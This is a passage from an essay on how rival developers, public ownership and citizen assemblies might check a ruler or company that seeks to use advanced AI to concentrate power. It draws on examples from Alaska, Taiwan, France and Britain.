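But rival developers may protect the public less well than a single developer would against a ruler who wants help with something unlawful. Suppose there are four developers, and each has an 80 percent chance of refusing him. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is only 41 percent (0.8⁴), so he has a 59 percent chance of finding one who will help, compared with 20 percent if there were only one developer. A mixed constitution has the opposite effect, because the ruler needs everyone's consent. If he needed all four developers to agree, his chance of success would be about one in 600.

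Real developers would not decide independently. They sell to the same government and depend on many of the same chip and data-centre suppliers. On 26 June, while Anthropic was still under restrictions, OpenAI said it would limit the release of its GPT-5.6 Sol model to approved customers at the administration's request. Its reasons may have been good, but two of the industry's strongest rivals had yielded to the same government in the same month.

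Rivalry can also fail if one developer gets too far ahead. Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh (2024) consider whether republican constitutions could limit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) cites their essay in arguing that superintelligence might not be compatible with democratic institutions. Republics have limited despotic power before, but Katzke and Futerman find it hard to believe that any limit would hold against power this great. They think the best result might then be an enlightened despot, which is also what Hall fears.

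They assume, without defending it, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Whoever controlled it could then defeat the rest of the country as well as foreign armies, and the balance would look like strengths of 3, 4 and 8. They think such an advantage would require a very sudden leap in ability. If progress were more gradual, rivals could keep up, and a balance like 3, 4 and 5 could last.

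Rivals could agree not to race. Katzke and Futerman describe two states that would each prefer that both hold back, but would race if they expected the other to. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state that trusts its rival to hold back therefore has no reason to race, and inspections could provide that trust. The same approach might work for companies, but it would need careful limits, because companies that meet regularly to agree on the pace of development could also agree on prices or on how to resist a new law.

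Stanger wants to give users more power over developers as well. She complains that the same company trains a model, owns the computers it runs on and sets the rules for using it. Her alternative has four parts:

- Tiering: people must prove who and where they are before using the most dangerous capabilities, while the rest stay open to everyone.
- Privacy: operators can prove what software their machines are running without reading what users do on them.
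- Federation: many local organisations run their own systems and connect them through shared standards.
- Portability: users can take their accumulated history and settings to another provider, as they can with a phone number.

Portability gives users leverage because they can threaten to leave. The threat works as long as the company wants their money and a decent alternative exists. Tiering could make some people easier to exclude. In June Anthropic had to shut off both models for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign. If it had known, it could have cut off only those users, and far fewer voters would have noticed.

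Stanger proposes that the federation consist of small AI systems in libraries, union branches and similar places. A county historical society could run one that answers questions about old deeds and newspapers and shows where each answer came from. It would have limited computing power and would be retired after three years unless the society's board renewed it. She estimates the full network would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years, compared with the $700 billion that the largest computing companies are expected to spend on infrastructure in 2026 alone.

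Such a network would help by making people less dependent on a few companies for information, but it would give them little to withhold from a government. A ruler with his own AI does not need the historical society's, and the limits on computing power would keep the local systems far behind his. Running AI on a laptop does not necessarily help either. Stanger points out that if the manufacturer can still change what the software may do, the manufacturer's control takes priority over the owner's.

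### The public as owners

A government could also give everyone a share of the companies or machines that earn the money, in the spirit of Harrington's agrarian law. It could put AI shares into individual accounts or a public fund, so that people who lost their jobs would still have an income.

They would have some leverage too, at least for now. AI companies need enormous sums to build data centres, and much of that money comes from ordinary people's savings and pensions. If large pension funds refused to lend or invest, a company would have to listen or find the money elsewhere. A company that could pay for its own data centres would need the pension funds much less. If shareholders sold their shares because they disliked its behaviour, somebody else would buy them, and the company would lose nothing directly.

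Ownership also does not always bring control. Zuckerberg owns roughly 13 percent of Meta but has about 60 percent of the votes, because his shares carry extra voting rights. If a government gave every citizen non-voting shares in AI companies, they would gain only an income. Voting shares would give them a formal say in the companies' decisions, but millions of small owners would find it hard to act together. A fund could vote on their behalf, but its managers would then hold most of the power, and a government that appointed the managers would control both the state and the companies.

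Alaska has tried something similar, paying nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built with oil revenue. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, faced a large deficit and cut the payment roughly in half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that he could, because the dividend needed the legislature's approval each year like other spending. Walker gave up his campaign for re-election in 2018, and the winner, Mike Dunleavy, had promised larger dividends.

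The residents received a popular payment but could not stop the governor from cutting it. They could punish him later only because they had the vote.

### Assemblies chosen by lot

A lottery solves one problem of scattered ownership by bringing a small group together and giving its members time to study a question. In 2024, after scammers flooded Taiwan with fake videos advertising investments, its digital ministry recruited a representative group of 447 citizens by text message to discuss online what the platforms carrying the advertisements should do. Support for making platforms reveal how their algorithms work fell by 27.5 points after the members considered the drawbacks. Nearly nine in ten backed a rule that platforms must detect and label AI-generated content. Stanger reports that within months the government drew on their concerns in a new law against fraud.

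The assembly helped to improve a law that the government already wanted. Blocking something the government wanted would be a harder test. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised in 2019 to pass on the proposals of a climate assembly of 150 citizens "without filter". He rejected three of their 149 proposals as soon as he received them, and the government later weakened many others. The members could complain, but they had no veto and controlled nothing that he needed.

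An assembly with a veto would be closer to McCormick's tribunate. It would have a recognised share in decisions, and choosing new members by lottery for each question would make it hard to bribe. It could still depend on the people it was supposed to check, because members would have to learn about AI from somebody. If they used a company's model to summarise the evidence about that company, they might not notice what the summary left out. They should probably hear from several experts with different employers and use at least two rival systems.

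Such a veto would be particularly useful with the expiry dates that Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recommend for AI's decision-making authority. The owner in case D would no longer benefit from deadlock, because he would lose his position unless he won approval again every few years. For example, an AI system that decides benefit claims might need the consent of 200 citizens every three years. They could ask about problems like those in Britain, where an automated fraud detection system wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims, and the staff who dealt with claimants relied on its results and could not explain them.

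If the 200 citizens vote no and the benefits office still has enough trained staff, it can switch off the system and process claims more slowly for a while. If it dismissed its staff years ago, switching off the system means that nobody gets paid, and the citizens will probably change their minds even though they have a legal right to refuse. The office could keep some human staff trained by having them decide a tenth of the claims, but it would spend more on wages and claimants would wait longer.
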